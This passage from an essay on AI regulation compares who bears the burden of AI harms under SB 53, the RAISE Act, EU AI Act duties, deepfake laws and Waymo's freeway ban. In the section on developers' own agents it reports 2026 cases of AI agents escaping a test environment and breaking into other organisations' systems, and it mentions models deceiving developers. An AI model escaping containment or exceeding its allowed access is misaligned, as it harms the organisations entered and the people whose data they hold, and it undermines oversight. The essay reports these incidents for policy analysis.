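SB 53 covers internal use more clearly. Large developers must send California's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the voluntary promises in it become legally binding. A developer whose framework promised little would have few duties under it, though it would have to explain its approach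 in public.

The American laws nearly required more. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's current law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

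Both states also set the bar for harm very high. SB 53 is about catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. A break-in at one clinic would fall far below that threshold. Millar (2026) argues in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that attention to future catastrophes has left the smaller harms of existing AI largely unregulated. The thresholds in these laws are consistent with that criticism. Still, a safeguard that a developer adds to stop an attack on a power grid will sometimes protect a clinic as well.

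President Trump ordered his administration to produce a voluntary framework by August 1, 2026. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked for it to cover every highly capable model, including those anyone can download. A company that restricts its own models has an obvious interest in its rivals doing the same, but the request also serves non-users, who can be hurt by both restricted and downloadable models. A developer can leave a voluntary framework when the safeguards become expensive, which is when non-users most need them. The secret reviews VandeHei described suggest the government can be more forceful in practice, but non-users can't rely on a power that officials use at their own discretion.

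Some people want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue for this in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* because they fear that dozens of conflicting laws would hold back useful technology. One national rule would be easier to follow than fifty. But if Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without a binding replacement, developers would have no specific legal duty in the United States to examine or reduce catastrophic risk.

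#### The postponed European duties

The EU's rules for high-risk systems would help non-users in more ordinary situations. Many of the people these systems affect never chose them, such as a job applicant whose letter is screened by AI or a pupil whose essay a program grades. The maker must first reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't remove, and then give the deployer information and training. Safety engineers rank precautions in roughly the same order. The maker must also show before sale that the system meets the requirements. A deployer, such as an employer, must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and usually tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them.

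Most of these duties were to begin in August 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law. According to the law's preamble, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay occurred because the technical standards companies need were late and many countries had not set up their supervisors.

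Those difficulties are real, since a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay will have effects long after 2027. A system already on sale when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer that installs a hiring filter in November 2027 could keep using it for years without the new protections. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

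### Sexual fake images

The European rule applies to programs that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, while the American rule applies mostly to the resulting picture, after someone has published it.

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers programs built for the purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the maker has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. A frontier developer therefore can't defend itself just by saying it intended its model for something else.

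The preamble lists measures that could count, including removing such material from the training data, filtering requests and monitoring for abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The developer therefore bears much of the burden of proving safety. The developer must also respond when users get around its safeguards, although the law takes into account how it released the system, for example as a free download.

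A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. Someone who uses the program privately is not a deployer under the Act, so criminal law has to deal with them. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish such fakes.

The EU's nudification ban does not require the woman in the photograph to do anything before the harm happens. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that removing images after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. That is more than twice the highest fine for breaking the duties on catastrophic risk, perhaps because a ban is clearer than a duty to mitigate. Victims do not receive the money, but they can complain to the authorities or go to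 court.

The ban has had little visible effect so far. On the day it took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, a Green member who had been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge the ban, and one site that operated under Estonian law appeared to have closed. But many operators may have no office or assets in Europe for a regulator to reach.

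The Commission has therefore asked Apple, Google and Meta, whose services connect users to the sites, how they keep these programs out of their app stores, search results and social networks. These companies may well be the cheapest cost avoiders, since Apple and Google can remove a program from the two app stores that most phone users in Europe use.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that fail to do so. The law does not require the makers of programs that generate the fakes to prevent them.

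The victim therefore has to act first. She must discover the image, find where it is posted and send a signed request that identifies it and states that she did not consent. If it appears on 20 sites, she may need to send 20 requests. Each site can then lawfully leave the image up for two days, and classmates who have seen it will still remember it after it is removed. Rapid removal is still valuable, especially when the program's maker is out of reach, and Europeans need it too for as long as the sites stay online. But it is a poor substitute for preventing the image, because it leaves most of the work to the victim, who has the least control over the program.

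### Driverless cars

The argument over who should adapt was unusually direct in the case of driverless cars. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night. According to a Los Angeles Times report that year, the car's sensors had detected her, but its software had rejected the reading as a probable false alarm.

Some months later, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whose venture fund had invested in the driverless-car company Drive.AI, suggested that the industry work with governments to ask pedestrians to be "lawful and considerate". Crosswalks and traffic signals would help the software predict where people might be walking. Ng pointed out that people had learned not to stand in front of trains and that drivers had learned to be careful near school buses.

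Some evidence supported the proposal. Maya Pindeus, who ran a company that modelled pedestrian behaviour, credited public campaigns with helping to reduce German pedestrian deaths from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. But cars, roads, speed limits and medical care also changed over that period, so attributing most of the fall to the campaigns would require better evidence.

In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea of asking the public to change its behaviour to suit driverless cars. He recalled that the industry had promised to fit the cars into existing streets and eliminate road deaths. If a government could change everyone's behaviour by asking, he argued, it could ask people not to drive drunk and save thousands of lives without any new cars. He also answered the comparison with trains by noting that driverless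 railways usually keep people off the tracks with glass walls and separate routes, at the railway's expense, rather than relying on everyone to behave.

Brooks had the better argument about who should adapt. A pedestrian gains nothing when a company releases a car that can't yet recognise her, and some people, such as small children, can't behave predictably even when asked. Ng was right that people adjust to new vehicles over time, which is a reason to make the vehicles easy to understand. Drive.AI tried to do this with bright orange paint and a screen that showed pedestrians when the car was waiting for them. Uber and Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, told the newspaper that they aimed to build cars that did not depend on people changing their behaviour.

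Waymo has since come much closer to that aim than Ng's suggestion implied was possible. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as reporting that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes across 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports an even larger difference for pedestrians and cyclists.

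Waymo chose the comparison, but independent research reached a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study covering about 50 million miles. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

This makes driverless cars the hard case for strict rules. A regulator that looked only at the 185 crashes might keep the cars off the road, and non-users would then face more dangerous human drivers. Even a pedestrian who never rides in a Waymo is safer if it replaces an ordinary taxi on her street. On Frick's view, which compares each person's prospects in advance, she could hardly object to the change. Someone a Waymo injures can still ask for compensation, since a human driver might not have hit her.

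Frazier and Thierer base their case against strict AI rules on this comparison. They write that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills to support driverless cars, and that excessive caution can create an "invisible graveyard". They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but the bills could probably have prevented only a small share. Some of the technology was still immature, as Uber's car had just shown, and Waymo's whole record of 271 million miles is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of what Americans drive in a single year. The argument is stronger now that the safer cars exist and the main question is how fast they may spread.

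#### California's freeway order

A good average can also hide a danger to particular people. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

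The DMV called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered closures with workers in them, even after earlier corrections. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide enough evidence that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles before it may return to the freeways. The state required Waymo, rather than road workers, to adapt and to prove that it had done so.

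Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also took its cars off freeways in its other markets, which California's order did not require. That was the second halt to its freeway rides in 2026.

The order may not make every road worker safer, because some passengers will take a human-driven car instead, and human drivers also crash into construction sites. To judge the order fully, the DMV would need to know how often they do so per mile. But unlike separate human drivers, a driverless fleet shares its software, so one mistake can send many cars into the same closure, though a good repair can also correct them all. The order calls for that repair while leaving Waymo's service on city streets, where its record is strong, so any loss of safety is probably small.

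General-purpose AI is harder to compare with what it replaces. A Waymo usually replaces another car on the same road, but nobody has shown that an AI agent that attacks a clinic replaces a more dangerous attacker. A developer that wants credit for being safer than the alternative should have to show which harm to non-users its model reduces, as Waymo can.

### When developers' own agents break in

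Several organisations learned in 2026 that another company's AI had been inside their systems. The developers' own announcements, as Millar lists them, describe accidents and not crimes by outside users:

| Whose system | Whose model | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | OpenAI | In July, that agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the company |
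| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | On September 10, to the agency, a break-in of June 18 |
| Three companies | Google | On September 18, to the public, break-ins from May |

OpenAI also announced on September 16 that it had found further breaches by its models. The developers deserve some credit for looking and publishing what they found. But in the Australian case the agency appears to have depended on OpenAI to tell it, and Google announced its incidents publicly about four months after they happened.

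Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires a developer to notify a company whose systems its agent has broken into. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. A break-in that physically hurts nobody would count only in narrower cases, such as when the model deceives its developer in a way that reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators.

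European data protection law requires much more of the organisation that was broken into. A clinic that discovers a leak of patient records normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and it must also tell the patients if the danger to them is high. The clinic could be fined for reporting late, while the developer whose agent caused the leak might have no equivalent duty to warn the clinic. Requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their agents had entered would add little work, because they already have the logs.

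The affected organisations also pay first, because each has to work out what the intruder saw and changed before it can trust its own systems again. The safety statutes do not require the developer to reimburse them, so they have to settle or sue to recover the money. American computer-crime law may not help much either, because it generally concerns intentional break-ins and the developers say they did not intend these.

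Millar mentions a US Senate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would put more of the burden of adapting on developers by making them build systems they can slow, pause or turn off. A switch would not have helped until someone noticed what the agents were doing, so a duty to monitor agents, including those in internal tests, matters at least as much.

### Slowing down voluntarily

Some developers have offered to do more than the law requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model act as people intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier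 model for research on making AI more capable.

The six-week delay to training will probably give non-users very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals are not waiting. Two or three days would not be enough for a clinic whose computer contractor visits every three months.

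The pause on releases could do more to prevent misuse. A criminal can't use a model that Anthropic hasn't released, though he may find another that is nearly as good. Anthropic gives up some sales during the pause, but it decides when its filters are good enough and can end the pause whenever it likes.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Developers would bear the burden of proof before each step, much as they do with a safety case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity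 misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Perplexity also has no direct connection with harm to non-users, because two models that predict text equally well could have very different safeguards.

An agreement between companies could last longer than one company's pause, but it creates a legal problem. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

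The subscribers are users with a legitimate interest in better and cheaper products. Antitrust law exists partly to protect that interest, since customers are often harmed when companies agree to compete less. But non-users, who are not parties to the suit, may benefit from the same agreement. A slowdown that delays a chatbot's next version by a month may slightly inconvenience each subscriber and give many hospitals time to repair their software.

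A company that delays its own model alone is fairly safe under antitrust law, and public support for slowing down does not amount to an agreement to do so. But the forecasters think that delaying alone, the measure developers are freest to take, achieves the least. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that required every developer to meet the same conditions would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with one another.

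### The four burdens compared

The table shows which party bears each burden in December 2026. "Liability law" means the rule itself gives victims no compensation, so they have to sue under other law.

| Law or case | Who must adapt | Who must prove what | Who pays for harm | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the most capable models | Developer | Developer documents its tests; the Commission must establish a breach | Liability law | Anyone exposed |
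| EU duties for high-risk systems, from 2027 | Developer, then deployer | Developer, before sale | Liability law | Applicants, pupils, patients and others whom the system affects |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer, as far as it has promised | Developer reports on its models; the state must establish a breach | Liability law | Anyone exposed |
| US federal framework | Developers that volunteer | Nobody, by law | Liability law | Anyone exposed |
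| EU ban on nudification programs | Developer, and deployers who would make such images | Largely the developer, for its safeguards | Liability law | People whose photographs are online |
| US Take It Down Act | Victim by sending a request, then the platform; users must not publish | Victim states that she did not consent | Liability law | People whose photographs are online |
| California's order to Waymo | Waymo, as developer and deployer | Waymo, before it returns to freeways | Liability law | Road workers and other road users |
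| The 2026 break-ins | Developer by its own decision; victims in repairing their systems | Nobody had to prove beforehand that the agents were safe | Victims at first, and the developer if it settles or loses in court | The organisations and the people whose data they hold |
| Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's proposed limits | Developer, by choice; users wait longer for new models | Developer, by standards it helps to set | Liability law | Anyone exposed |
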